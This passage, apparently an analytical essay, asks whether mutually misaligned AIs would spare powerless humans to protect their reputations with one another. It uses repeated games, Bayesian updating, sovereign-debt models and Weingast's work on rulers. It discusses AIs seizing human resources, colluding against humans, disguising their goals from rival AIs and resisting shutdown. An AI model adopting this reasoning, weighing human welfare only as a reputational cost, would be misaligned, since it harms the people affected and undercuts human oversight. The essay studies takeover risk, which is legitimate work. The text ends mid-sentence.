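# Would rival AI systems protect humans for the sake of their reputation with one another?

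## What the argument claims and what it assumes

Much of the writing on the dangers of advanced AI is about what a single system would do to people if it pulled far ahead of every other. In a multipolar world, by contrast, several advanced AI systems have different goals and none controls the others. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an online essay, sketches two routes to such a world. The AI companies might stay roughly level, so that many systems of similar ability arrive together. Or one company might lead and run several systems at once as part of a plan for keeping them safe.

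People disagree about whether humans would fare better among several rival AI systems than under one. They disagree most sharply about the case where humans are much weaker than any of the AIs and the AIs do not care about them. The protective argument is that each AI would still treat humans well, because the others would take its conduct toward humans as evidence of how it would treat other AIs. The opposing view is that the AIs would settle matters among themselves and give humans no standing.

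The disagreement can be illustrated with three AIs of about equal strength, A, B and C, which trade computing power and have agreed who may use which data centres. A could seize a human city's power supply to run its own machines, and the inhabitants could neither prevent this nor punish A afterwards. B and C have no interest in the city or its people, but they will see what A does.

### The four links

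The protective argument predicts that A will leave the power supply alone. It gets there by four links:

- The AIs need one another's trust.
- They can see how each of them treats humans.
- They take an AI's conduct toward humans as evidence of how it will treat them.
- They act on that evidence, in ways that cost the offender something.

Trust here is nothing warmer than a prediction. B lends A computing capacity because B expects to get it back, and if B stopped expecting that, A would have to pay more, post some security or go without. The need for trust depends on the balance of power, which is why the argument assumes parity: rough equality of power, such that no AI is stronger than all the others combined. If A holds 40 per cent of the three systems' combined strength, B and C can outmatch it together. At 60 per cent A can ignore what they think. (How much equality it takes to deter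 A is a harder question than the definition suggests.)

B can easily see what A did in the case of the city, because a blackout is conspicuous and A has an obvious motive. This would be harder if A ran the grid under contract and let the supply to homes decline over ten years. B would then have to work out whether the decline was due to neglect or bad luck, and whether A or someone else was responsible.

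The inference from A's treatment of the city to its likely treatment of B is less secure. Unlike the people A robbed, B can hit back, so B may reasonably wonder whether the robbery reveals anything about how A would treat an equal. Even if B concludes that it does, B still has to act on that conclusion, and cutting A off would mean giving up its own profitable dealings with A. B might prefer to let C do the punishing.

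If any of the four assumptions fails, A's reputation gives it no reason to hold back. The argument is attractive because none of them requires an AI to value human life. It would apply even to misaligned AIs, meaning those whose makers failed to give them the intended goals, as long as they cared about their dealings with each other.

The argument depends on reputation, meaning what others expect of an agent based on its past conduct. The closest published statement of it is Chakrabarti's *epistle to the successor* (2025), an open letter that asks future AIs to spare humanity and revises a 2023 letter by James D. Miller and others. Chakrabarti tells the AI that sustaining the conditions humans need would show prospective collaborators that it respects property and can live alongside others. He says that treating life on Earth well might also signal trustworthiness to any extraterrestrial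 civilisation the AI later meets, and that even a small chance of such a meeting would justify sparing humanity because the AI would give up so little. This reasoning is sound if the sacrifice really is small. For example, an AI that gives up 1 unit to avoid losing a partnership worth 1,000 comes out ahead on average if the chance of otherwise losing it exceeds one in a thousand.

The letter is a plea, though, and Chakrabarti calls the exercise probably quixotic. The collaborators and aliens he has in mind are mostly hypothetical and lie in the future, whereas B and C are present and could respond the same day, which ought to strengthen the deterrent. But an alien civilisation has no stake in the city, while B and C may each have a city of their own within reach, so they have reason to ask what rule they would like to live under before they condemn A for breaking one. Chakrabarti does allow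 that several powerful AIs may exist at once, but he warns only that one of them might secretly share human values and fight on humanity's side. The reputational argument has to work even if humanity has no such ally.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued the opposing view in point 34 of his list of lethalities (2022). He wrote that a world of humanity and twenty superintelligences with different goals has a natural equilibrium in which the superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity. In an equilibrium, no party can do better by changing only its own conduct. His argument relies on the AIs being able to reason reliably about each other's code, which humans cannot do.

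### How cooperation can last without an enforcer

Both sides of this dispute assume that AIs with different goals could cooperate, even with no court or police over them. Game theory has a standard explanation of how this could work.

In each period, two AIs meet and play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each chooses to cooperate with the other or betray it. Each receives a payoff R if both cooperate and a smaller payoff P if both betray. An AI that betrays a cooperator receives T, the largest payoff, and its victim receives the smallest. In a single meeting, betrayal yields a higher payoff whatever the other AI does, so both betray and receive P, although both would have preferred R.

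Repetition changes the incentive to betray. Suppose each AI cooperates until the other betrays it, then betrays in every later period. An AI considering betrayal must now weigh a higher payoff in one period against lower payoffs in all the periods that follow. The comparison depends on its discount factor, δ, which is the weight, between 0 and 1, that it gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 values a unit of payoff next period at 0.9 units now, a unit the period after at 0.81, and so on.

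Cooperating forever is then worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1−δ). Betraying now and living with the retaliation is worth T + δP/(1−δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ),

and multiplying through by (1−δ) and collecting terms gives

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

The numerator is the immediate gain from betrayal, and the denominator is the difference between the payoff from a successful betrayal and the payoff from the mutual betrayal that follows. Cooperation is easier to sustain when the immediate gain is small and mutual betrayal is bad for both sides.

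If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and the victim of a one-sided betrayal gets 0, the threshold discount factor is (5−3)/(5−1), or 0.5. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 gets 30 from lasting cooperation and 5 + 9 = 14 from betrayal, so it cooperates. An AI with a discount factor of 0.4 gets 5 from cooperation and about 5.67 from betrayal, so it betrays.

A patient AI may still fall below the threshold if it expects to be replaced. Suppose it gives the next period a weight of 0.9 but thinks there is a 50% chance that a newer system will have replaced it by then. Its effective discount factor is 0.45, so in this example it betrays. Forgiveness also weakens the threat. If the injured AI retaliated for only one period and then resumed cooperating, the betrayer would gain 2 today and lose 2 tomorrow, so any discounting would make the betrayal worthwhile.

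People sometimes keep their promises even when breaking them would benefit them more. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, gives the usual explanation: people deal with the same partners repeatedly, a reputation for keeping promises is useful among them, and humans evolved a sense of honour that holds even when a particular partner has nothing more to offer. It also denies that an AI would need anything like human honour to get the practical benefits. If so, an AI would behave well only when it calculated that doing so was to its advantage.

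The city's inhabitants, however, are not players in this game. A's continuing partners are B and C, and seizing the power supply takes nothing from either. The formula protects the city only if B and C respond to the seizure as they would to a betrayal of themselves. With the same numbers as before, A's dealings with B and C together bring it 3 per period, and the seizure adds 2 in the period when it happens. If B and C retaliate permanently, A's total at a discount factor of 0.9 falls from 30 to 14, so A leaves the city alone. If B and C carry on as before, A receives 5 now and 3 in every later period, for a total of 32. In that case no discount factor is high enough to stop A, because the seizure causes it no later loss.

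I would not read the repeated game as evidence for either side, then.

It shows that cooperation can last, but so can several other patterns. If every AI expects betrayal, each does best by betraying. If every AI expects the others to keep their agreements with AIs but ignore how humans are treated, none gains by objecting alone, and the result is the world of Yudkowsky's point 34. Reputation therefore protects humans only if the AIs count mistreating humans as a breach.

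### Protections that rest on what humans are worth

Two other arguments that self-interested AIs might spare humans are easy to confuse with the reputational one. In both, the AI holds back because humans have something it wants.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026, *Virginia Law Review*) starts from current law, under which an AI system is its developer's property. A developer whose system has somewhat wrong goals has a strong reason to switch it off or retrain it. The system has an equally strong reason to resist, since it cannot pursue its goals once it is off. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best to disempower or destroy the other, even though the fight would be ruinous for both. As a remedy, they propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs done to them.

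They argue that a grand peace treaty would not work, because after a breach there would be nobody left to sue. They also have little faith in a bare right not to be shut down, because it helps one side only at the other's expense and humans could not credibly promise to honour it permanently. They want contract law to enable many small exchanges, such as computing power for a cure to a disease. Each exchange leaves both sides a little better off, and the prospect of all the later ones makes peace worth more than victory.

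The argument depends on humans still having something valuable to offer. Salib and Goldstein think this will hold for longer than many expect. Humans may stay better than AIs at some tasks. Even if they do not, an AI's time may become so valuable that it makes sense to leave less valuable work to people. Economists call this comparative advantage.

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, drops the assumption that humans can punish an AI and asks what competition would do instead. In his model, a local AI wants the zinc that humans produce, and equally strong AIs rule the neighbouring areas. The local AI can steal all the zinc or skim, leaving people enough that they stay. If it steals, people permanently move part of their production to a rival that takes less. The AI skims when its discount factor is high enough, a condition with the same form as in the repeated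 game. Suppose stealing brings 10 once, skimming brings 6 every period, and the AI gets only 2 per period after production has moved. The threshold discount factor is then (10−6)/(10−2), or 0.5.

This safety is modest. Thompson's AI never trades honestly in that model, because skimming always gains it more, and he calls the outcome a "market for theft". The safety also depends on the AIs continuing to compete. If they collude, people have nowhere else to go, and Thompson turns to a separate model in which a patient AI taxes its captive humans but leaves them enough to keep producing. In a further model, the AI has only one opportunity to take from humans, who respond by producing only what they need to live on. An AI that wants more must pay in advance, and it will do so if the delayed gain from trade is worth at least as much to it as ignoring humans.

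Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three failures at once: humans cannot impose sanctions, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. But all of his models without sanctions also assume that the AI wants what humans make, and his conclusion should include that condition. He defends the assumption by comparative advantage, as Salib and Goldstein do. For a self-sufficient AI that does damage only as a side effect, he suggests that humans could pay it to stop, which again assumes that they have something it would accept.

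Guive Assadi's case for AI property rights is closer to the reputational argument. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he says that his proposal does not need AIs to want any human labour, and that humans could live purely on the income from what they own. The AIs' own stake in secure property would protect humans because, as he argues in *The case for AI property rights*, each AI would fear being the next target.

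Comparative advantage gives humans less protection than it may seem to once they occupy something that an AI could use. Suppose the people of the city do work for A worth 1 unit per period, while the electricity they consume would be worth 4 units per period in A's data centres. A may well prefer hiring them to doing the work itself, and still prefer the electricity to both. A would lose 1 unit per period if they carried out a threat to stop working, but it would gain the electricity if they carried out a threat to leave. Contract law does not help them either, unless somebody other than the inhabitants is willing to enforce it against A.

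The reputational argument is needed for this hard case, in which humans can neither retaliate nor offer much. If A took the electricity and lost the workers, it would gain 3 units in every period. The inhabitants can't change that figure, so any reason for A to hold back has to come from B and C.

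## What an AI's treatment of humans tells its rivals

B and C lose nothing when A takes the city's power supply, but they may learn something about A. How much they learn depends on what kinds of AI they thought A might be beforehand. Suppose B has three kinds in mind:

- A keeper keeps faith with everyone, humans included.
- An opportunist betrays anyone, human or AI, when it expects to gain by it.
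- A discriminating type keeps faith with other AIs but not with humans.

B mainly wants to know whether A is an opportunist, because only an opportunist is likely to betray B. The trouble is that an opportunist and a discriminating type would both take the power supply. (If B could read A's code and find out directly, it might not need the city as evidence at all.)

### The inference in numbers

No agent is perfectly consistent, so assume that a keeper harms humans with probability 0.05, perhaps by accident, while an opportunist or a discriminating type does so with probability 0.9. An opportunist betrays a rival AI with probability 0.9, and the other two do so with probability 0.05. Before A does anything, B thinks there is a 30% chance that A is a keeper, a 30% chance that it is an opportunist and a 40% chance that it is a discriminating type. These figures are only illustrative, since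 nobody knows the real ones. The chance that A will betray B is then

0.3 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.305, or 30.5%.

Now A harms the city. B updates its beliefs about A's type with Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a belief from evidence. B multiplies the prior probability of each type by the chance that an AI of that type would harm the city, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

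| Type | Prior probability | Chance of harming humans | Product | Probability after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 2.3% |
| Opportunist | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 | 41.9% |
| Discriminating type | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.360 | 55.8% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.645 | 100% |

B's new estimate of the chance of betrayal is 0.023 × 0.05 + 0.419 × 0.9 + 0.558 × 0.05, which comes to 40.6%.

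If A could have harmed the city but treated it well, B would use the chances of good treatment, which are 0.95, 0.1 and 0.1. The products are 0.285, 0.03 and 0.04, which total 0.355. The probability that A is a keeper rises to 80.3%, the probability that it is an opportunist falls to 8.5%, and the chance of betrayal falls to 12.2%.

To see whether these changes matter, suppose B is considering a deal with A. B gains 1 unit if A keeps to the deal and loses 1.5 units if A betrays B. If the chance of betrayal is p, the deal's expected value to B is (1−p) − 1.5p, or 1 − 2.5p, so B should accept only if p is below 40%. Before the seizure, the expected value is about 0.24 units, so B accepts. Afterwards it is slightly below zero, and B stops dealing with A even though B does not care about the city.

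The protective argument works here, but only narrowly. If B had put discriminating types at 42% instead of 40%, and the other two at 29% each, its estimate of the chance of betrayal after the harm would have been 38.9%, and it would have kept dealing with A. A small change in the terms of the deal would have the same effect. Higher stakes can also make B wary of A from the start. If B stood to lose 3 units from a betrayal, it would deal only if it put the chance of betrayal below 25%, so it would refuse an AI it knew nothing about but accept one that had treated humans well.

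The result changes more when B thinks that most AIs are discriminating types. Suppose the priors are 0.05 for keepers, 0.05 for opportunists and 0.9 for discriminating types. The chance of betrayal then starts at 0.0025 + 0.045 + 0.045, or about 9.3%. If A harms humans, multiplying each prior by that type's chance of doing so gives 0.0025, 0.045 and 0.81. The probability that A is an opportunist rises only from 5% to 0.045/0.8575, or 5.2%, and the chance of betrayal rises to 9.5%. If A treats humans well, the chance of betrayal falls to 8.0%. Harm to humans would make B stop dealing with A only if B's loss from betrayal were between about 9.6 and 9.8 times its possible gain from the deal, and the ratio is unlikely to fall in so narrow a range.

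The following table varies the share of discriminating types and divides the remainder equally between keepers and opportunists.

| Share of discriminating types | Chance of betrayal beforehand | After harm to humans | After good treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.5% | 85.5% | 13.1% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 59.6% | 12.7% |
| 40% | 30.5% | 40.6% | 12.2% |
| 60% | 22.0% | 26.0% | 11.3% |
| 90% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 8.0% |

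The more common B thinks discriminating types are, the less it learns from how A treats humans. AIs also have less to fear from each other as these types become more common. If 90% of AIs were of this kind, AIs would trust each other fairly well, and A's rivals would have almost no reason to care what it did to the city.

A long record of harm does not solve this problem. Opportunists and discriminating types harm humans equally often in this example, so B can learn from harm that A is not a keeper, but not which of the other two types it is. With the original priors, the ratio of opportunists to discriminating types is 3 to 4, and it stays the same however many cities A robs. B's estimate therefore can never rise above 41.4%, and the first seizure already takes it to 40.6%.

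The share of keepers matters too. Yudkowsky's side claims on If Anyone Builds It that an AI probably won't value keeping promises for its own sake. If so, keepers may be rare. Suppose 2% of AIs are keepers, 42% are opportunists and 56% are discriminating types. B's estimate of the chance that A will betray it starts at 40.7%. It rises only to 41.4% if A harms humans, because B expected that anyway, but falls to 35.5% if A treats them well, which would surprise B. B would not deal with A by default, but A could win it over by treating humans well.

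### When default in one place spoils credit in another

Economists have studied a similar problem in government debt. Foreign lenders have little legal recourse against a country that refuses to repay, and they no longer rely on military force to collect. The traditional explanation was that countries repay anyway because a defaulter would lose its reputation and be unable to borrow again. In 1989 Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff pointed out that this threat does not deter a country that can still save abroad.

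Suppose a loan of 1 pays for a project that yields 1.5, and the government owes 1.11 with interest. If it repays, it has 0.39 left to spend. If it defaults, it can deposit 0.9 in a foreign bank, spend 0.6, and get back 1 from the bank in time to pay for the next project. By repeating this, it can fund every later project without borrowing and spend 0.6 each time instead of 0.39.

Cole and Kehoe (1998), in *Models of Sovereign Debt*, replied that this argument assumes a partial reputation, meaning that conduct in one kind of relationship affects trust only in that kind. In their model of general reputation, people who see a government behave badly in one relationship stop trusting it in others. If a government defaulted on its bankers, an oil company that was about to sign a drilling lease with it might then back out.

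Not every additional relationship helps. In the working-paper version, Cole and Kehoe (1997) first add a second group of lenders who also refuse to lend after any default. This does not change the government's decision, because defaulting on both groups doubles both what it gains and what it loses. They then add workers who put in effort every period and trust the government to pay them afterwards. This relationship provides benefits that never run out, and the government cannot replace it with a bank deposit.

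Cole and Kehoe's *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt* (1997) gives the condition for a government to pay both its bankers and its workers when the relationship has no end date. Cheating both groups must save the government no more than the value, after wages, of all the future work it would lose. Suppose it owes the bankers 1.11 and the workers 1, the workers produce 1.5 each period, and the government's discount factor is 0.9. Cheating would save 2.11 now but lose a future surplus worth 4.5, so the government pays. If the workforce were three-tenths as large, cheating would save 1.41 and lose only 1.35, so the government would default.

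This still doesn't explain why the workers should care how the government treats the bankers. Cole and Kehoe point out that the same model has equilibria in which they don't. The workers keep working as long as the government pays them, and the bankers anticipate this and don't lend. B and C could likewise keep trading with A as long as it kept its agreements with them, whatever it did to the city.

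Cole and Kehoe give the workers a reason to distrust a government that defaults on its bankers by making them slightly unsure which kind of government they face. A normal government weighs costs and benefits, while an honest one also suffers a large loss from breaking any contract, whether with bankers or with workers. If a government defaults on its bankers, the workers know that it is not honest and refuse to work for it. The game has a known last period, in which a normal government would cheat them, and because they expect this, they cannot trust it in any earlier period either. A normal government therefore has to honour both contracts or break both. With enough periods to come, even a tiny chance that the government is honest can sustain large loans.

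A tiny share of keepers may not be enough to protect humans in the same way. In Cole and Kehoe's model, a government that is not honest will eventually cheat the workers too. A discriminating type, however, can cheat humans without ever cheating other AIs, so B may be certain that A is not a keeper and still have good reason to trade with it.

Cole and Kehoe acknowledge that some other kinds of doubt about a government would not make its bad reputation spread, but they say reputation will still support lending as long as at least one type strongly dislikes breaking both contracts. This can be true if workers assume that any government that defaults is a normal one. But if there is also a discriminating type, which cheats bankers but would never cheat workers, then workers who think they may be dealing with that type have reason to stay after a default. A normal government can then default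 on its bankers and pass for the discriminating type. An opportunist AI could rob the city and do the same.

Cole and Kehoe's main historical example is Peru. In 1985 the new president, Alan García, limited payments on the foreign debt to 10 per cent of exports and revoked the contracts of foreign oil companies, one of which he later nationalised. Capital flight accelerated, even though paying lenders less should have reduced the government's need to take money from anyone else. In 1987 García announced a plan to nationalise the banks and insurance companies. Cole and Kehoe conclude that investors had correctly taken his treatment of creditors as a sign of how he would treat them.

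The example shows that distrust can spread from one group to another, though it is a single episode and investors may have had other reasons to leave. Its resemblance to the case of the city is also limited. Peru's creditors, oil companies and domestic investors all held property under the same government's protection, so an investor had no obvious reason to think that García would rob foreign bankers but spare people like himself. B does have such a reason, because it is an AI and the people in the city are not.

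### The hen and her eggs

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), use this difference to reject the inference altogether. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the book's online supplement, they argue that an AI that steals from humans most likely wouldn't look like a thief to another AI, any more than a man looks like a thief when he takes eggs from a hen in his barn. An AI could violate human property rights and respect those of other AIs without inconsistency. They also note that people did not respect the property rights of dodos, or even, until fairly recently, those of humans from other cultures.

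Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2023) take the opposite view in *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, a letter that Chakrabarti later revised. They warn an AI that if it eliminated humans and took their possessions, other advanced AIs might see this as a breach of property rights and trust it less. One reader, writing as an AI that cares nothing for humans, asked why other AIs with no love of humans would find it less trustworthy. Chakrabarti keeps the claim in his version but makes an exception for an AI that is certain it will eventually dominate all the others.

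The three-type calculation shows what each side has to assume. The hen example could work in two ways. Most men may be discriminating types, who take eggs from hens but would not rob a neighbour. This is a claim about the priors and corresponds to the bottom row of the table. Alternatively, even the most scrupulous man may take eggs, because he does not think a hen can own anything. In that case keepers behave like everyone else. If a keeper harmed humans with probability 0.9, all three types would treat the city alike, and B's estimate would stay at 30.5% whatever A did.

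Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a discriminating type is possible. History has plenty of examples, such as merchants who dealt honestly with one another while seizing land from people overseas. But this doesn't show how common the type would be among AIs. If 20% of AIs were of this type, evidence of harm to humans would raise B's estimate of the chance of betrayal from 39.0% to 59.6%, and B would be foolish to ignore it. The hen example seems decisive because everyone knows how people treat hens. B would have no such experience of AIs and would have to estimate the share of each type from what it knew about how people had built and trained them.

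The example also leaves out promises. A farmer has no agreement with his hens, but A may have signed a contract to supply the city with electricity. If A breaks that contract, it has done to the city what B fears it will do to B. Some discriminating types might take things from humans that they never promised to leave alone, yet be reluctant to break a promise, even one made to humans. Suppose they broke contracts with humans with probability 0.3 instead of 0.9, and the other figures stayed as in the first example. A breach would then raise B's estimate from 30.5% to 61.7%. A's rivals should therefore pay more attention to broken agreements with humans than to other harms, and humans who have agreements with AIs would be somewhat better protected than those without.

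Chakrabarti's side has a weakness of its own, which he partly concedes. He suggests that sparing humanity could also establish an AI as a trustworthy creator in the eyes of AIs that it builds later. In a footnote he says that his intuitions about such norms come from human conditions, including short lives and similar minds, and would probably not apply to an AI without significant modification. Similar minds matter a great deal here. When people judge a stranger by how he treats a waiter, they rely on knowing roughly how kindness and honesty go together in humans. B cannot assume that they go together in A. The correlation might be strong if A's makers had trained it to be considerate and honest towards everyone, and absent if they had trained the two separately. (Experimenters can test whether language models make this inference about each other, but that would not show whether the inference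 was correct.)

Whatever B thinks of A's character, it might also object to the seizure because one successful seizure could make others more likely. In Assadi's comparison with Alaska, the other 49 states do not confiscate Alaskans' property partly because each would wonder whether it was next. On AXRP, his interviewer Daniel Filan objected that Alaskans are much like other Americans, while humans who produce nothing are not much like AIs. The objection resembles the hen example, but it challenges the fear of further seizures rather than the inference about A's character. B could still fear being next even if it were sure that A was a discriminating type, since some other AI might follow A's lead.

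### Why conduct toward the powerless can say more

The differences between humans and AIs discussed so far weaken the inference, but the inability of the city's people to retaliate strengthens it. If A leaves their power supply alone, it can't be because it fears them.

B can learn much less about A from watching it honour an agreement with C than from watching it spare the city. A keeper would honour the agreement, but so would an opportunist if C could detect a breach and punish it at once. Years of good conduct among equals may therefore show only that they were watching each other. If an opportunist under such close supervision keeps the agreement with probability 0.9, and the other types with probability 0.95, seeing A keep it lowers B's estimate of betrayal only from 30.5% to 29.5%. The estimate fell to 12.2% when B saw A spare the city.

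This is useful to B because, although A and B are about equal now, A might gain an advantage later, or B might have to hand over something valuable and wait a long time for payment. B needs to know how A behaves when the other party cannot retaliate, and A's treatment of the city is evidence of that. The bankers in Cole and Kehoe's model care about honest governments for a similar reason. Cole and Kehoe interpret the honest type as the bankers' slight suspicion that the government may repay for some reason beyond the narrow costs and benefits.

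The same consideration makes the discriminating type look less safe to other AIs. A might keep its agreements with B because B is an AI, or because B is strong. Both motives are consistent with robbing the city, and they produce the same conduct while B remains strong, but only the first would protect B if it became weak. An AI with the second motive is an opportunist that hasn't yet had a chance to exploit B. B should therefore be slow to conclude from A's good record with other AIs that A is a safe partner, particularly if none of those AIs was ever too weak to defend itself against A.

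Still, an AI's restraint toward humans is informative to its rivals only if nothing else explains it. They would learn little from restraint that required almost no sacrifice, and leaving Earth its sunlight might be such a case. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* compares that sacrifice to a man with $170 billion giving up $77.

A may also treat humans well because it knows B is watching. The 2018 online essay *Defect or Cooperate* imagines an AI called Clippy that wants only to make paperclips but lives among other AIs that are friendly to humans. Clippy treats humans well to hide its real goal. It is confident that it could fool people into thinking it was friendly too, but it worries that the other AIs will eventually demand its source code, discover the goal and destroy it.

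Cole and Kehoe's model includes a formula for how much a disguise of this kind reduces the value of the evidence. If p is the probability that a government is honest, and σ is the probability that a normal government would honour its contract anyway, then after the government honours the contract the probability that it is honest becomes

p / (p + (1−p)σ).

If p = 0.1 and a normal government would pay only 10% of the time, payment raises the probability that the government is honest from 10% to 53%. If a normal government would pay 90% of the time, payment raises that probability only to 11%.

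This creates a problem for the protective argument, because better behavior weakens the incentive that produced it. Suppose that opportunists and discriminating types learn that rivals are watching and reduce their chance of harming humans from 90% to 20%. With the original priors, good treatment now lowers B's estimate only from 30.5% to 29.1%. Harm raises it only to 37.9%, because a larger share of the remaining harm comes from keepers' accidents. This is below the 40% threshold, so B would go on dealing with an AI that harmed humans, and opportunists and discriminating types would no longer have a reason to behave. In this example, the threat that B will stop dealing with them no longer works once their chance of harming humans falls below 52.5%.

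The feedback depends on keepers sometimes harming humans by accident. If keepers never harmed humans at all, any harm would prove that A was not a keeper, as default does in Cole and Kehoe's model. B's estimate would then jump to 41.4% however rare harm had become, and the threat would hold. Humans would therefore benefit if rivals could tell accidents from deliberate harm, because keepers' accidents would no longer hide deliberate harm by other AIs.

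Harming humans could even make an AI look more trustworthy to B. Opportunists have more to hide from B than discriminating types do, so they might be quicker to treat humans well as a disguise. If opportunists reduced their chance of harming humans to 0.2 while discriminating types stayed at 0.9, harm would lower B's estimate of betrayal to 16.7%, and good treatment would raise it to 41.1%. B would then deal with the AI that had robbed the city and refuse the one that had spared it. This would be unlikely to last, because opportunists would drop the disguise once it began to lose them partners.

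## How the treatment of humans could become a shared test

B may see A rob the city, conclude that A is probably an opportunist, and still trade with it. Whether breaking off makes sense depends on what C does. If C breaks off too, A loses both its partners and has to offer something to win them back. If C keeps trading, A gets most of what it needs from C, and C takes over the trade that B gave up.

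### A game between the two rivals

Suppose B and C must each decide whether to deal with A or shun it, without knowing what the other will do. An AI that deals with A gets 2 whatever the other does. If both shun A, each gets 3, because together they can make A give them something in exchange for dealing with it again. An AI that shuns A alone gets 0. B's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | C deals with A | C shuns A |
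|---|---|---|
| B deals with A | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| B shuns A | 0, 2 | 3, 3 |

B does better by doing whatever it expects C to do, whether that is shunning or dealing. Both shunning and both dealing are therefore equilibria, although B and C would each prefer both shunning. If B thinks C will shun with probability p, shunning is worth 3p to B on average, so B should shun only if p is at least 2/3.

If B thinks C is only 50% likely to join in (p = 0.5), shunning A is worth 1.5 to B, which is too little, so B keeps dealing with A. B and C might both be certain that A is dangerous and want to shun it, yet keep dealing with it because each thinks the other is only 60% likely to join in. They need to know more about each other, since more evidence about A's character would not help.

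A can also make the problem worse at little cost by offering each of them a discount. If the discount raises the payoff from dealing to 2.5, the threshold rises from 2/3 to 5/6.

### Focal points and common knowledge

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people match each other's choices when they cannot talk. They often succeed by finding a focal point, an option that each person chooses because they expect the others to choose it. The online essay *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* illustrates this with two people who have agreed to meet in Paris the next day but have not set a place or time. It suggests that most readers will probably choose the Eiffel Tower at noon.

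The essay then changes what the two people know. In one version, you have lost your phone and don't know whether your friend has sent you directions and thinks you have them. In another, the network is down across Paris and this is common knowledge, meaning that you both know it, you both know that the other knows it, and so on. You would probably go to the Eiffel Tower in either version, but you would be much more confident of meeting your friend there in the second.

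A citywide blackout would be close to common knowledge among the AIs, but evidence buried in maintenance logs would not be. Suppose B and C each have an independent 80% chance of finding such evidence, and each plans to shun A if it does. When B finds the evidence, it puts the chance that C has found it too at 80%, which is enough for B to shun A. If a fourth AI, D, has the same independent chance, and a boycott works only if B, C and D all join, the chance that both of the others have found the evidence is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. That is too low, so B deals with A. If B published the evidence, all three could act on it, but B would have to be willing to accuse A openly.

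*Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon, 2006) describes the same difficulty among citizens who can unseat a ruler only if enough of them rebel. If each citizen judges the ruler by a private signal, such as their own welfare, they struggle to pose a credible threat. If the signals are also unreliable, they sometimes rebel when they would have been better off not rebelling. The equivalent among AIs would be a boycott of a keeper whose accident looked like theft.

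The Paris essay argues that a focal point becomes more reliable as more participants try to find it, because the most common answer gets easier to predict, which in turn encourages more of them to take part. Whether this carries over to a boycott depends on how many AIs the boycott needs. Suppose ten AIs are considering whether to shun A, and each thinks that each of the others will independently do so with probability 0.75. If six are enough, an AI that shuns A needs at least five of the other nine to join it. The chance of that is about 95%, so shunning is worth 2.85. If all ten are needed, the chance falls to about 7.5% and shunning is worth only 0.23, so every AI deals with A.

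B and C could treat robbing humans as a breach even if neither cares about humans. Myerson points out in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* that when a game has several equilibria, a shared idea of justice can single one out, which gives selfish players a reason to follow it. The Paris essay predicts that if very different civilisations gave moral verdicts while each trying to match the most common answer, they would agree fairly easily on simple claims such as "lying is bad".

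But the essay uses such verdicts to mean only that an act such as lying counts against a plan, and it allows that the plan may still be worth carrying out. B and C could likewise agree that the seizure counts against A without knowing whether it counts enough for a boycott, so they also have to converge on a response.

### Weingast's ruler and his divided subjects

Political scientists have similarly asked why a ruler with an army would respect anyone's rights. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) argues that a ruler does so out of self-interest, when his subjects would otherwise act together against him. To act together, they must agree on what counts as a violation, but they rarely agree on their own because their interests differ. A ruler can exploit this by robbing one group and sharing the proceeds with another, whose support keeps him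 in power.

For example, suppose a ruler takes 3 from one of two groups and gives 1 to the other. He falls only if both groups resist, and resisting costs each group 1. The favoured group would therefore lose 2 by resisting, 1 from the cost and 1 from the lost bribe. If it takes the bribe instead, the ruler will rob one group, chosen at random, in every later period. Each group then loses 3 half the time and gains 1 half the time, an average loss of 1 per period. With a discount factor of 0.9, those future losses amount to 9 today. If resistance would end the robberies and the favoured group expects the other group to resist, it should resist too.

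Weingast applies his model to England's Glorious Revolution. The Tories had largely stood by while Charles II suppressed their Whig opponents. When his successor, James II, turned on the Tories too, the two parties joined against him, and in 1689 the Declaration of Rights listed which royal acts were illegal. Each party then had a written list to judge the next king by, and knew that the other party had it too.

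B and C need a list of this kind, but the people of the city cannot help enforce it as the Whigs could. In Weingast's setting, the victims supply part of the force that brings the ruler down, and they can help defend another group if he later turns on it. Suppose the ruler in the example always robbed the same helpless group and always paid the other one. The favoured group would collect 1 in every period, worth 10 in total, and would have no reason to resist, however patient it was.

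Any pact would therefore have to be between B and C. Each would promise to act when the other was in danger, and harm to humans would be their signal to do so. They could also choose a signal unrelated to humans.

A pact can last a long time while leaving people out. *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* (Mittal and Weingast, 2013) concludes that constitutional democracy in the United States was self-enforcing by about 1800 "but for the issue of slavery". Slavery repeatedly brought the country to a crisis until the Civil War ended slavery. Even then, according to the paper's abstract, the self-enforcing democracy that returned was "for white males". This is not an encouraging precedent for humans. Slavery endangered the pact partly because free citizens disagreed about it, and AIs with no interest in humans would have less to disagree about.

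### What would make humans a usable test

B and C have no parliament to write their list. Hadfield and Weingast's *What is Law?* (2011) models a legal order that has no central enforcer and relies on people to punish offenders themselves. Medieval Iceland and Gold Rush California kept order roughly this way. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), Hadfield and Weingast argue that people can sustain such punishments, which include refusing to cooperate with an offender, only if they share a stable, open, universal and clear scheme for deciding what is punishable.

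The treatment of humans has three advantages as the basis for such a scheme:

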